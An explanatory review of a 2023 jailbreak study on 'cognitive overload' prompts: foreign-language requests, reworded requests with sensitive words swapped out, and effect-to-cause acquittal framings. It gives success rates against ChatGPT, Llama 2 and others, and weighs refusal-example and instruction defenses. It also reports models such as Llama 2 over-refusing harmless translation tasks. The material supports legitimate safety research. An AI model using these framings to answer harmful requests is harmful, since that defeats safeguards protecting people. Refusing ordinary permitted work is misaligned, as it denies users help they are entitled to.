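# Nan Xu on jailbreaking language models through cognitive overload

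## Nan Xu's work and the argument from cognitive load

In research on the safety of large language models, cognitive overload is a proposed reason why some prompts get a model such as ChatGPT to answer requests it would normally refuse. The term comes from psychology, where it describes a person who has more to keep in mind than working memory can hold. In *Cognitive Overload*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to language models, claiming that a prompt that is hard to process, because of its language, its wording or the reasoning it demands, weakens a model's safety behavior. They tried three kinds of such prompts, reported harmful answers from every model they studied, and found that two simple defenses did little to help. The conference version (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) appeared that June in the Findings of NAACL, a large computational linguistics meeting.

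Nan Xu, the lead author, was then a doctoral student at the University of Southern California (USC). She had studied computer science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Technical University of Berlin, and her early research included controlling traffic signals with reinforcement learning and adding noise to text to protect privacy. Her paper on Look-back Decoding, a method for generating open-ended text, won an Outstanding Paper Award at the EMNLP conference in 2023. She also coauthored AutoDAN, a paper at the ICLR conference in 2024 about an algorithm that writes jailbreak prompts. *Alumni* (2023), a list that USC's Information Sciences Institute (ISI) keeps up to date, gives her advisers as Muhao Chen and Xuezhe Ma and her thesis title as *Building Trustworthy LLMs: Ensuring Inference-Time Coherence and Factuality*. She defended the thesis in June 2025 and is now a research scientist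 at Google DeepMind.

Chen, the last author of *Cognitive Overload*, had moved to the University of California, Davis by the time of the paper. Fei Wang and Bangzheng Li were at USC, Ben Zhou was at the University of Pennsylvania, and Chaowei Xiao was at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

Only two papers on Xu's own publication list, *Cognitive Overload* and AutoDAN, are about jailbreaks. Her only public statements about the risks of AI are in her papers and on her homepage, where she says she aims to build trustworthy language model systems. Several researchers share her name, so it is easy to credit her with other people's work. For example, the ACL Anthology's author page for *Nan Xu* includes a 2025 benchmark for answering questions about charts that is not on her list.

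### Safety training and jailbreaks

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large collection of writing, some of which could help a person do harm. Developers therefore add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. They may train it on examples of good replies (supervised fine-tuning), or have people compare replies and train the model toward the ones they prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Many developers also practice red teaming, in which testers attack the model to find failures that the developer can fix. Xu and colleagues tested models that had gone through very different amounts of this safety work. They classed Vicuna, WizardLM and Guanaco as having no safety alignment, MPT as having only supervised fine-tuning, and Llama 2 and ChatGPT as having both human feedback and red teaming.

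A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its safety training should make it refuse. Some methods of finding jailbreaks require the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, because the attacker uses them to calculate which changes to a prompt will help. The cognitive overload prompts are black-box attacks, meaning the attacker only has to send prompts and read replies, so they can target a commercial chatbot as easily as a model that anyone can download.

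Researchers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests they count as answered, but studies differ in how they decide what counts. Xu and colleagues counted a reply as a success if it contained none of the refusal phrases on a fixed list, such as "I am sorry". Under that rule, a useless, rambling reply still counts as a successful attack.

### Jailbreak research in 2023

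The paper came near the end of a busy year for jailbreak research. After the release of ChatGPT, users traded hand-written jailbreaks on social media, many of which asked the model to play a character who ignores the rules. Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to search automatically for suffixes that made a model comply when attached to a harmful request, and found that the same suffixes often worked on commercial models too. Youliang Yuan and colleagues got past GPT-4's safety training by chatting with it in cipher. Separate groups led by Zheng-Xin Yong and Yue Deng had already tried harmful requests in languages other than English. Xu and colleagues, who survey this work, argued that nobody had yet aimed an attack at the way a model organizes its processing. They also pointed out that Zou's suffixes tend to be gibberish, which a filter for improbable text can catch, whereas the overload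 prompts are fluent.

### Cognitive load theory

The psychologist John Sweller developed cognitive load theory to explain why people can solve a problem and learn very little from it. In *Story of a Research Program*, Sweller recalled that the theory probably goes back to an experiment in which undergraduates solved puzzles using two possible moves. Because of the numbers chosen, each puzzle could be solved only by alternating between the moves. The students solved the puzzles easily, but very few discovered this rule.

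Sweller (1988), in *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving*, offered an explanation and supported it with a computational model and experiments. On this account, experts differ from novices mainly in having schemas, organized knowledge in long-term memory that lets them recognize a type of problem and know what to do about it. Novices fall back on means-ends analysis, in which they compare where they are with where they want to be, look for a move that narrows the gap, and repeat. This takes up so much processing capacity that too little remains for building a schema.

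Later statements of the theory put figures on the limit. People can hold roughly five to nine items of new information in working memory, for no more than about 20 seconds, and fewer items if they have to combine or compare them. Familiar material largely escapes the limit, because a schema packs many items into one. The theory also divides load into two parts. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the task itself. Extraneous load comes from anything else that uses up capacity, such as a badly designed lesson or worry about failing. The two add up, so overload occurs when

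intrinsic load + extraneous load > working memory capacity

and both learning and reasoning then suffer.

Most remedies cut extraneous load. One of the best studied is the worked example. Novices learn more from studying a problem with its solution than from solving an equivalent problem themselves, an effect Sweller and Graham Cooper investigated with algebra in 1985. The benefit shrinks as learners improve, and worked examples can become an extra burden for advanced students. Other remedies change the surroundings. Anna Fisher and colleagues found that children in a decorated classroom were less likely to stay focused and got lower test scores than children in an undecorated one. People also do better on eyewitness-memory tasks with their eyes closed, because this frees capacity they would otherwise use to monitor the room.

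### From overloaded people to overloaded models

Xu and colleagues start from the premise that language models increasingly think and reason like people. People reason badly when a task exceeds their working memory, so perhaps a model behaves badly when a prompt demands too much of it. The bad behavior they study is answering a harmful request that the model would have refused in plain English. The argument works only if refusing takes effort. The model would have to understand the request, recognize it as harmful and then decline, and a prompt that is harder to understand would have to leave too little capacity to recognize the harm.

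Xu and colleagues then look for ways to make a prompt harder. Multilingual overload puts the harmful request in a language other than English, or introduces it after a switch of language. This is the only part of the paper with something like a scale of load. Yong's and Deng's groups had sorted languages by how much text in each was available in public datasets or in the models' training data. Xu and colleagues objected that the amount of text doesn't predict well how a model handles a language. On translated versions of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, GPT-4 scored much higher in Indonesian, Ukrainian and Greek than in Mandarin and Japanese, although more text exists in the last two. Word order fits the scores better. On a scale of how far a language's word order lies from that of English, Indonesian is at 0.107, Ukrainian at 0.116 and Greek at 0.119, against 0.210 for Mandarin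 and 0.531 for Japanese, so Xu and colleagues used this distance in their experiments. Five languages are weak evidence for the measure, but it does give a testable prediction that attacks should succeed more often as the distance grows.

The second kind of prompt, veiled expression, rewords a harmful request to remove its sensitive words. The idea came from a known fault of heavily safety-trained models, which sometimes refuse harmless requests because they contain an alarming word. Xu and colleagues took this as a sign that some models detect harm mainly from surface wording. Without those words, the model has to work out the concealed meaning before it can respond properly, and the researchers treat that extra work as cognitive load.

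In an effect-to-cause reasoning task, the model receives a prompt describing an outcome and has to infer what could have caused it. Doing this well conflicts with refusing, and Xu and coauthors wanted to know whether the conflict would overload the model's safety check.

For defenses, Xu and colleagues took two existing techniques and matched each to a remedy from psychology. In-context defense places one or two examples of harmful requests and proper refusals before the user's prompt, much as a teacher gives a novice worked examples. A defensive instruction is a sentence added to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) that reminds the model to look for unsafe content. The researchers compare this reminder to closing one's eyes to distractions. The table shows the full analogy.

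| In cognitive load theory | In *Cognitive Overload* | What the authors measured |
|---|---|---|
| Limited working memory | No specific counterpart | Nothing |
| Load | Unfamiliar language, veiled wording, a conflicting reasoning task | Word-order distance from English, for the language prompts only |
| Poor learning or reasoning | Answering a harmful request | Attack success rate |
| Worked examples | In-context defense | Change in attack success rate |
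| A quieter environment | Defensive instruction | Change in attack success rate |

The gap in the first row matters most. A model has limits that one could compare to working memory. Its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is finite, but the overload prompts are far too short to fill it. The computation it performs for each piece of text is also finite. Xu and colleagues do not say which limit they mean, and no experiment in the paper shows a model reaching one.

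*Cognitive Overload* measures load only in part. Its measure of word-order distance does not depend on whether an attack succeeds, but it describes the language of a prompt, not the effort the prompt demands of a model. The paper has no such scale for veiled expression or effect-to-cause reasoning. Psychologists can ask learners how much mental effort a task took and compare the answer with how well they did. In *Cognitive Overload*, the only sign that a prompt has exceeded a model's capacity is that the model fails to refuse, which is what overload is supposed to explain. Xu and colleagues could have given the models harmless tasks in the same demanding forms to see whether their answers got worse, but they ran no such test. They also acknowledge that they did not consider the quality of the harmful answers, so we cannot tell from the results whether an "overloaded" model reasons poorly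 in general or only refuses less.

The analogy with cognitive overload requires a selective kind of failure. An overloaded student usually does the task badly, but a model that gives a useful answer to a harmful request in Gujarati has interpreted the request correctly and produced a competent reply, failing only to refuse. Sweller's puzzle solvers are a closer match, since they finished the puzzle but missed the rule behind it. Applying their case to models, however, requires assuming that a model short of capacity loses its safety check before its other abilities. The same pattern would also appear if safety training had included few prompts of these kinds, even with no shortage of capacity.

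Some defenses also match their remedies better than others. Examples of refusals resemble worked examples because both show the right response to a type of problem. The comparison with closing one's eyes is much looser. A person who shuts their eyes has less to process, whereas a defensive instruction gives the model another sentence to process and another thing to check. If capacity were the bottleneck, we might expect the instruction to make matters worse.

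### The reason for publishing

In their ethics statement, Xu and colleagues say they hope the work will help expose the risks of jailbreaks and encourage others to find similar attacks and ways to mitigate them. They judge that publishing does little additional harm because they used only standard sets of harmful requests that had already gone through ethical review in earlier work. That reasoning applies better to the requests than to the methods, which were the paper's new contribution and need no special access or equipment. They had a stronger argument available for the multilingual prompts, since Yong's and Deng's groups had already made the basic weakness public.

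## The attack experiments and what they measured

Xu and colleagues tested ten open models from five families: the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Vicuna, WizardLM and Guanaco, and two 7-billion-parameter MPT models, one tuned for chat and one for following instructions. They also tested ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301). All the models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next piece of text, so chance played little part in whether an attack worked.

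The harmful requests came from two collections. AdvBench, which Zou's group had published with its suffix attack, has 520 instructions on subjects such as cybercrime, threats, discrimination and misinformation. The researchers describe the much smaller MasterKey as 55 questions, five for each of 11 scenarios that chatbot companies prohibit. However, they name only nine scenarios, and most of their percentages cannot come from 55 questions. A rate of 22.2%, for example, is 10 questions out of 45 but would be 12.2 out of 55. So they probably used 45 questions, five for each of the nine scenarios. With 45 questions, one reply changes the rate by 2.2 percentage points.

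The researchers' list of refusal phrases has 28 entries, including apologies, openings such as "As an AI", and the single words "illegal" and "unethical".

### Requests in other languages

The researchers translated the requests into 52 languages and tested each model in the languages it supported. Including English, there were 20 languages each for Vicuna, WizardLM, Guanaco and MPT, 28 for Llama 2 and 53 for ChatGPT. The researchers ranked the languages by how much their word order differs from English. Swedish is the closest, Indonesian and Mandarin are farther away, Japanese is near the end of the ranking, and Punjabi, Gujarati and Kannada are the farthest.

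The attack success rate rose with a language's distance from English for Vicuna, MPT, Guanaco and ChatGPT. WizardLM had high rates in every language other than English, and Llama 2 had low rates in all of its languages. The pattern on MasterKey was similar, with higher rates overall.

The overload argument predicts this rise, but the rise does not show that word order is the cause. Much less text exists in Punjabi, Gujarati and Kannada than in Swedish or French, so a shortage of training data would produce much the same curve. Japanese could help separate the two explanations, since it has plenty of text and a very different word order. The researchers show the trend only in graphs, though, and do not test one explanation against the other.

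They repeated the experiment on two newer OpenAI models, using only English and the three most distant languages. These are the success rates on AdvBench, in percent:

| Model | English | Punjabi | Gujarati | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0301) | 0.0 | 83.1 | 86.7 | 92.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | 0.4 | 71.9 | 51.0 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (1106) | 0.4 | 17.9 | 6.2 | 22.3 |

The newer models were still vulnerable, as Xu and colleagues stress, but their improvement is just as striking. GPT-4 Turbo's rate in Gujarati corresponds to 32 replies out of 520. Vulnerability also no longer rose consistently with a language's distance from English, since both newer models resisted Gujarati better than Punjabi, which is closer to English.

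On MasterKey, GPT-4 Turbo's rate was 44.4% in plain English and between 62.2% and 73.3% in the other three languages. The English rate may be high more because of the questions than because of the model. MasterKey's scenarios include politics and unauthorized professional practice, and a model can often answer questions on these subjects without doing harm.

The researchers also tried switching languages within a conversation. They took a keyword from each harmful request, wrote a harmless first question about it, supplied a Wikipedia passage as the model's answer, and then made the harmful request. When the first turn was in English and the request in another language, ASR again rose with that language's distance from English. Vicuna, Guanaco and the larger WizardLM complied more often than when they received the foreign-language request alone. When the first turn was in another language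 and the harmful request in English, models such as Vicuna, ChatGPT and the MPT chat model refused most of the time.

Both orders require a switch of language, so switching alone does not seem to overload a model. The language of the harmful request matters far more. The overload account could still hold if English is easy for these models whatever came before it, because the load would then be gone by the time the model reads the request. It is also unclear why an English first turn helps the attack, because that turn adds a passage on the topic as well as a change of language. The researchers could have separated these two effects by holding both turns in the second language.

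### Llama 2 and harmless requests

Llama 2 fits the pattern worst. Xu and colleagues attribute its low attack success rate to excessive caution. To test this, they took 520 questions from UltraChat, a collection of harmless conversations, and inserted a sensitive phrase from an AdvBench request at the beginning, middle or end of each. They asked the models to translate the result into French, which gives a model no good reason to refuse. The Llama 2 models refused considerably more often than the others. They refused some questions even without an inserted phrase, and they refused more often when one was added.

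The researchers translated the French replies back into English and searched them for the same 28 phrases, so a correct translation of a sentence containing "illegal" would count as a refusal. This scoring flaw would affect every model, so it does not explain why Llama 2 stood out.

Better evidence comes from studies in which people read the replies. For *XSTest* (2023), Röttger, Kirk and colleagues wrote 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about killing time at an airport, and labeled the answers by hand. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%. Those figures fell to 14% and 15.6% without Meta's original system prompt. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. The researchers concluded that models like Llama 2 are too sensitive to particular words. The problem continued after Llama 2, and *Beyond Over-Refusal*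 (2025) includes a refused translation request among its examples.

Over-refusal makes Llama 2 less useful, but refusing a harmful request in Korean is still what its developers wanted. Sensitivity to English words does not easily explain that refusal, since the Korean request contains none. Llama 2 may refuse most requests in less familiar languages. The researchers could have checked this by giving it harmless requests in those languages, but their translation task used English questions.

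### Reworded requests

For veiled expression, the researchers had another model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, reword each request in three ways. The first was a plain paraphrase. For the second, they asked for a paraphrase without sensitive phrases. For the third, Mistral picked out the most sensitive word and replaced it with a positive or neutral one. The table gives ASR on AdvBench, in percent, for seven of the nine models tested this way.

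| Model | Original | Plain paraphrase | Sensitive phrases avoided | Sensitive word replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.0 | 1.3 | 6.7 | 32.3 |
| Llama-2-7b | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 21.0 |
| Llama-2-13b | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 18.1 |
| Vicuna-7b | 3.1 | 6.9 | 11.9 | 38.1 |
| Vicuna-13b | 0.8 | 8.3 | 87.5 | 87.9 |
| Guanaco-13b | 13.8 | 69.0 | 94.0 | 97.7 |
| MPT-7b-instruct | 93.1 | 92.9 | 91.7 | 94.4 |

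A plain paraphrase made little difference to most models, although Guanaco-13b was a large exception. Replacing the sensitive word had a much bigger effect, even on Llama 2. This supports the researchers' suspicion that some models detect harm mainly from surface wording. But if they do, a reworded request succeeds because it lacks the wording they detect, and it need not be any harder to process than the original.

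Rewording can also change what a request asks for. In the paper's example, a request for a tutorial on tricking people into doing things they don't want to do becomes a request for one on persuading people to do things they may not at first be inclined to do. A salesperson or a parent might reasonably ask for the second, and a model that answers it has not clearly failed. Xu and colleagues chose Mistral because its paraphrases changed the words but kept a similar meaning, but they do not report how many of the 520 requests were still harmful afterward. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of drift in other attacks, including one that rewrites requests and turned a question about stealing sensitive information into one about ordinary theft.

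### Reasoning from effect to cause

The effect-to-cause prompts describe someone who was tried for the act in the harmful request and acquitted. The model has to suggest how that could have happened. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in percent for five of the nine models, before and after Xu's team put the requests in this form.

| Model | AdvBench, before | AdvBench, after | MasterKey, before | MasterKey, after |
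|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.0 | 88.3 | 31.3 | 84.4 |
| Vicuna-13b | 0.8 | 68.1 | 37.8 | 66.7 |
| Llama-2-13b | 0.2 | 43.5 | 22.2 | 53.3 |
| Llama-2-7b | 0.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| MPT-7b-instruct | 93.1 | 93.8 | 95.6 | 88.9 |

Two starting rates differ slightly from those in the paper's rewording results. In those results, Llama-2-7b starts at 0.2% on AdvBench, a difference of one reply, and ChatGPT starts at 31.1% on MasterKey. Of ChatGPT's two figures, only 31.1% corresponds to a whole number of MasterKey's 45 questions.

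The jump for ChatGPT is the largest in the paper for an attack in English. The two Llama 2 models are more informative about the overload explanation. If a smaller model has less capacity, we would expect it to become overloaded first, yet the 7-billion-parameter version hardly changed while the 13-billion-parameter version went from almost no successful attacks to 43.5%. Vicuna shows a milder version of this pattern, with 50.2% for the smaller model and 68.1% for the larger. Guanaco shows the reverse, with 83.8% for the smaller model and 68.3% for the larger. Perhaps the larger Llama 2 was better at carrying out an unusual task, in which case its compliance reflects ability more than overload. Parameter count is only a rough guide to capacity, so three pairs of models can't show whether the explanation is right.

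Xu and colleagues conclude that their prompts "can jailbreak all studied LLMs successfully", which is too strong for some of the models. Against Llama-2-7b, the effect-to-cause prompts succeeded 26 times out of 520 on AdvBench and did not change the success rate on MasterKey. The claim holds for this model only because rewording worked better, succeeding 21.0% of the time on AdvBench.

MPT-7b-instruct complied with nearly everything in plain English, so there was little safety behavior to get around. On MasterKey, the effect-to-cause prompts lowered its compliance, apparently by three questions. The two WizardLM models are missing from both the rewording and the effect-to-cause results, so the only evidence about them comes from the language experiments. Overall, most of the models became more compliant under at least one kind of prompt, often by a lot.

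### What the success rate counts

ChatGPT's 88.3% means that 459 of its 520 replies contained no phrase on the list, not that all 459 gave harmful advice. A model asked how an accused person might win in court could answer that the police arrested the wrong person, that a witness was unreliable or that the prosecution missed a deadline. A reply consisting of these ordinary legal defenses would count as a success, even though it would give no help with the crime. The paper prints only the opening of one such reply, in which ChatGPT offers several scenarios, and leaves out the scenarios.

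The rule can also misclassify harmful replies as refusals. A reply with detailed criminal advice would count as a refusal if it called something "illegal", and a discussion of court cases is quite likely to use that word. The list also includes "As an", so a fully compliant reply containing "As an example" would count as a refusal. The true number of harmful answers could therefore be lower or higher than 459.

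Phrase matching was common at the time. *JailbreakEval* (2024), a toolkit for scoring jailbreak attempts, ranks it second among the methods researchers used, at 23.1%, and notes that each study had its own list of phrases. Because the method is free and instant, *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) still uses a list of 30 phrases to score about 215,000 replies, but it also reports a language model's verdicts. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, calls phrase matching a weak proxy for actual compliance.

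Phrase matching can produce very large errors. Liu and colleagues ran five attacks with 200 AdvBench requests and had five graduate students judge the replies. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, phrase matching gave success rates between 46.5% and 90.5%, while the students' rates were between 6.5% and 11.5%. For the smaller Llama 2 model, the ranges were 33.5% to 88.0% and 4.0% to 15.5%. Part of the gap arises because the students counted only detailed, workable guidance as a success. None of the five attacks was Xu's, so we cannot use these figures to correct the 88.3%. They do show that phrase matching can give a rate near 90% even when very few answers are useful.

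Translation is another problem in the language experiments. To save money, the researchers used a free translation model with 1.3 billion parameters to put the replies into English before searching for refusal phrases. A polite refusal in Kannada might come out as "it is not possible to help with this", which contains no phrase on the list. If the translator was worse at languages further from English, the search would miss more refusals in those languages, and ASR would appear to rise with distance even if the models behaved the same. This may also skew the comparison between Vicuna and Llama 2, because Vicuna replied in the user's language and its refusals had to be translated, while Llama 2 refused in English whatever the language of the prompt.

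Translation is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because GPT-4 Turbo's rates were low in the same three languages, which means the phrase list caught most of its refusals. GPT-4 Turbo is an imperfect control, however. Röttger and colleagues found that GPT-4 nearly always refused with the same short apology, which is easier to translate than the longer and more varied refusals they saw from other models.

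In an appendix, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete list can inflate ASR and that replies counted as successful may be off topic. They chose not to use a second model as a judge because its predictions would introduce other problems, and they left more accurate evaluation to future work. Their concern about model judges was reasonable, since Liu and colleagues found that a widely used GPT-4 judge overestimated success by 27% on average.

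Judges have improved since then. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), people labeled 600 replies by their content, disregarding refusals and disclaimers, and the automated judges agreed with them on 89.0%. The judges counted only 2.3% of the failed attacks as jailbreaks, but they missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. In Mu's comparison, the best of six judges agreed with human labels on 92.3% of one set of replies and 95.2% of another. Both sets were entirely in English, so they are little evidence that judges would do as well on replies in Kannada.

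In the 2023 paper's one check on content, the researchers scored ChatGPT's replies to the Punjabi, Gujarati and Kannada prompts with two preference models, which predict how much people would like a reply. They compared these scores with those of harmless answers and of the sample harmful answers that come with AdvBench. The Open Assistant model gave the harmless answers 4.0, the harmful samples −3.2, and ChatGPT's replies between −2.7 and −2.9. This is the best evidence in the paper that the replies were harmful, although people may also dislike a reply because it is confused or off topic.

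The other model gives much weaker support. On its scale from 0 to 1, the harmless answers scored 1.0, the harmful samples 0.9, and ChatGPT's replies 0.7, so it barely separated the harmless answers from the harmful samples. The researchers say both models can recognize harm because their training included a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. But according to the model card *SteamSHP-XL*, this one learned only from the helpfulness part of that dataset and from votes on Reddit. A low score may just mean the reply was unhelpful, which would be evidence against a successful jailbreak. The researchers report no such check for the reworded requests or the effect-to-cause prompts.

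## The defense experiments

Xu and colleagues tested their two defenses on seven models: both Llama 2 models, the smaller Vicuna, the smaller Guanaco, both MPT models and ChatGPT. They tested each defense against the effect-to-cause prompts and the requests that replace the most sensitive word with a milder one. They report no defense results for requests in other languages.

### Examples of refusals

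Wei, Wang and colleagues introduced in-context defense in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023). The method places sample refusals before the user's prompt. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and relies on language models' tendency to continue patterns from earlier in their input.

Wei and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified picture in which a language model mixes two ways of responding, a harmful mode with weight λ and a safe mode with weight 1 − λ. A typical refusal is at least e^Δ times as likely to come from the safe mode, so each example shifts the balance toward it. To bring the risk of a harmful reply within ε of the safe mode's own risk, a developer needs no more than k examples, where

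k = (1/Δ) × [ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε)]

Safety training makes λ small, so the middle term almost vanishes and a few examples can be enough. But examples can't make the model safer than its safe mode, so adding more won't help if the model, even in that mode, fails to detect the harm in a reworded request and answers it.

Wei and colleagues' results also varied a lot between models. On Vicuna, two examples cut the success rate of a suffix attack from 60% to 4%. The success rate of the PAIR attack, in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt, fell only from 59% to 48%. Two examples worked far better against PAIR on Llama 2 (26% to 2%) and GPT-4 (20% to 2%).

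In the examples that Xu and colleagues used, someone asks openly in English for something harmful, such as a tutorial on identity theft, and the model refuses. A worked example normally shows a student how to solve the type of problem they are about to face, but none of the paper's examples contained a veiled request or a question about a trial. They showed the model how to refuse but not how to recognize a disguised request.

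### The defensive instruction

For the effect-to-cause prompts, Xu and colleagues added a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to consider unsafe parts of the request and of its own reply "before providing helpful and honest answers". Besides the comparison with closing one's eyes, they cite research in which students did better in exams after writing about their worries, another case where a change outside the task frees up capacity.

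### Results

The table gives ASR on AdvBench, in percent, for six of the 14 combinations of model and prompt type.

| Prompt type | Model | No defense | Two examples | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect-to-cause | ChatGPT | 88.3 | 42.6 | 61.7 |
| Effect-to-cause | Llama-2-13b | 43.5 | 0.0 | 49.3 |
| Effect-to-cause | MPT-7b-instruct | 93.8 | 93.2 | 98.0 |
| Veiled expression | MPT-7b-instruct | 94.4 | 14.8 | 94.5 |
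| Veiled expression | Vicuna-7b | 38.1 | 45.4 | 67.3 |
| Veiled expression | Guanaco-7b | 47.9 | 70.9 | 88.0 |

Two examples lowered ASR in 11 of the 14 combinations, while the instruction raised it in eight. Two of those increases amount to one reply or less, but others are very large. Average ASR across all 14 combinations was 48.7% with no defense, 33.5% with two examples and 53.6% with the instruction.

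Xu and colleagues conclude that existing defenses "can hardly mitigate" the attacks. This is a fair description of the instruction, since more than 60% of the effect-to-cause prompts still succeeded even in its best result, on ChatGPT. But it understates how much examples helped Llama 2. With them, successful effect-to-cause attacks on the larger model fell from about 226 to none, and the success rate of the reworded requests fell from 18.1% to 2.3%. Two examples helped ChatGPT less, halving its effect-to-cause rate but leaving it above 40%.

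The pattern also fits the classroom analogy badly. Worked examples help novices most, so we might expect the models with the least safety training to gain the most. But Vicuna and Guanaco, which had none by the researchers' classification, became more compliant with reworded requests. Perhaps the examples mainly bring out a habit of refusing that a model already learned in training. MPT-7b-instruct is hard to explain this way, because it answered nearly all requests in plain English, yet two examples made it refuse most reworded ones. It may have copied the refusals when a request looked like the examples. That would explain why the same examples did almost nothing against the effect-to-cause prompts, which have a very different form.

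On MasterKey, two examples lowered the attack success rate in nine of the 14 combinations, while the instruction raised it in nine. Most of the rates measured with a defense fit totals of 42 or 44 questions rather than 45, so a few questions seem to be missing. The missing questions could explain two of the nine reductions, which are small.

The scoring may overstate how well in-context defense works. Every sample refusal contains phrases from the list that the researchers used to detect refusals. A model that had been refusing in other words might copy the sample wording, which would lower ASR even if the model refused no more requests than before.

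A bigger omission is the defenses' effect on ordinary users. Llama 2 already refused many harmless requests, and with two examples it refused every effect-to-cause prompt in AdvBench. It might have refused any question about an acquittal, including a law student's. The researchers could have checked by adding the defenses to their own test with harmless UltraChat questions. Wei and colleagues did look for side effects and found little change on GLUE and MT-Bench, but these general tests of language ability and helpfulness don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests that look suspicious.

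The researchers also report no results for defenses that retrain the model or for separate filters that check prompts or replies. In an appendix, they say they evaluated earlier defenses built against optimized suffixes, but their tables don't include the results. These defenses look for improbable text or check whether small random changes to the prompt alter the response. The researchers expected them to struggle because the overload prompts are fluent and don't depend on exact spelling.

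### Why a defense might backfire

Xu and colleagues do not explain why ASR sometimes rose, so any explanation is conjecture. The amount of extra text can't be the main cause, although a defense does give the model more to process and so could add to the overload. Two examples add much more text than the one-sentence instruction, yet they gave a lower ASR in all 14 combinations on AdvBench.

The wording of the instruction is a more likely cause. It told the model to think about safety and then give a helpful answer, without saying that the model could refuse. A model might therefore answer and add a warning, which would count as a successful attack if the warning contained no listed phrase. Examples could also backfire, because a softened request may look harmless after two blatant requests for crimes.

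Later results support the idea that wording matters. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested two instructions that explicitly told the model to refuse harmful requests. Both made all five models in the comparison safer against six jailbreaks. The better of the two raised the smaller Llama 2 model's share of safe replies from 86.5% to 95.5%, whereas the 2023 instruction had barely affected that model. The attacks and the scoring also differed from those of 2023, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

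Wang and colleagues also found that examples can weaken an instruction. One of their instructions described safe answering as the model's task. When they added three sample refusals to it, the share of safe replies from Qwen-7B-Chat fell from 96.5% to 82.9%. Three harmless exchanges lowered it further, to 75.3%. They attribute this to "attention dilution", meaning that a model divides a fixed amount of attention over its whole input, so each addition leaves less for the instruction. Dilution does not explain why examples often helped when the instruction described the model's role instead, since that instruction should lose attention too. Averaged over four sets of requests, the effects were small and varied widely. Dilution also seems too weak to explain how one added sentence took Vicuna from 38.1% to 67.3%.

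### Defenses in 2025 and 2026

The two defenses from 2023 still look weak compared with newer ones. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared 15 defenses and many combinations of them. They gave each type of attack a fixed number of tries and counted a request as jailbroken if any try worked. On Vicuna and GPT-3.5, in-context defense with ten examples cut ASR by an average of 12.1%, which would lower a rate of 80% to about 70%. A self-reminder, which is a safety instruction in the system prompt, cut it by 18.1%. The two together cut it by 30.5% but also reduced the quality of ordinary answers by 13.9%.

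Separate guard models did far better. A pair that screened prompts before they reached the main model cut ASR by 86.7%, and combinations that also checked the replies cut it by about 95% or more. Luo and Han tried three of these setups on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and ASR fell by 84.8% to 100%. Without a defense, neither model refused any of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts. The pair of prompt filters raised refusals to 1.2%, and the setups that also checked replies raised them to 7.2% to 8.0%. The researchers left out the strongest commercial models because the attacks almost never worked on them in pilot runs.

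*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that breaks a prompt into a structured summary, rebuilds the request from the summary alone, and compares the result with the original. If important content has disappeared, the system flags the prompt as suspicious. A separate check looks for harmful meaning in the original prompt, and the system blocks the request if either check flags it. The table compares the system with older defenses on the open model Qwen2.5-72B. Both columns show percentages averaged over several sets of requests.

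| Defense | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 0.1 |
| In-context defense | 20.1 | 0.5 |
| Self-reminder, original version | 11.4 | 2.8 |
| Self-reminder, optimized version | 9.7 | 1.1 |
| SmoothLLM | 0.4 | 96.4 |
| DoubtProbe | 3.3 | 1.9 |

The suffix defenses mentioned in the 2023 appendix include SmoothLLM, which runs several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the results. In the table, it stopped nearly all attacks by refusing nearly everything, so ASR alone is a poor measure of a defense. DoubtProbe is much better at blocking attacks while still answering harmless requests, although its refusals of harmless requests rose to 4.6% when Yin and colleagues built it on a Llama model. It was also weaker against attackers who could adapt to it. The most successful adaptive attack, a version of the AutoDAN algorithm Xu helped develop,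 had an ASR of 22.0%.

Refusal rates can depend heavily on how researchers set up a defense. Yin and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3, a widely used guard model, led to refusals of 80.9% of harmless requests. Luo and Han used the same guard to check replies and measured only a 4.1% loss in the quality of ordinary answers, so their setup probably refused far fewer harmless requests.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has published two papers on its own filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to read prompts and another to read replies as the model writes them. They generated the training data from written rules about permitted and forbidden content, and included translated and paraphrased versions of the examples. A Claude model with the classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that were not in the training data, compared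 with 14% without them. The refusal rate on real user traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the compute needed to run the model rose by 23.7%.

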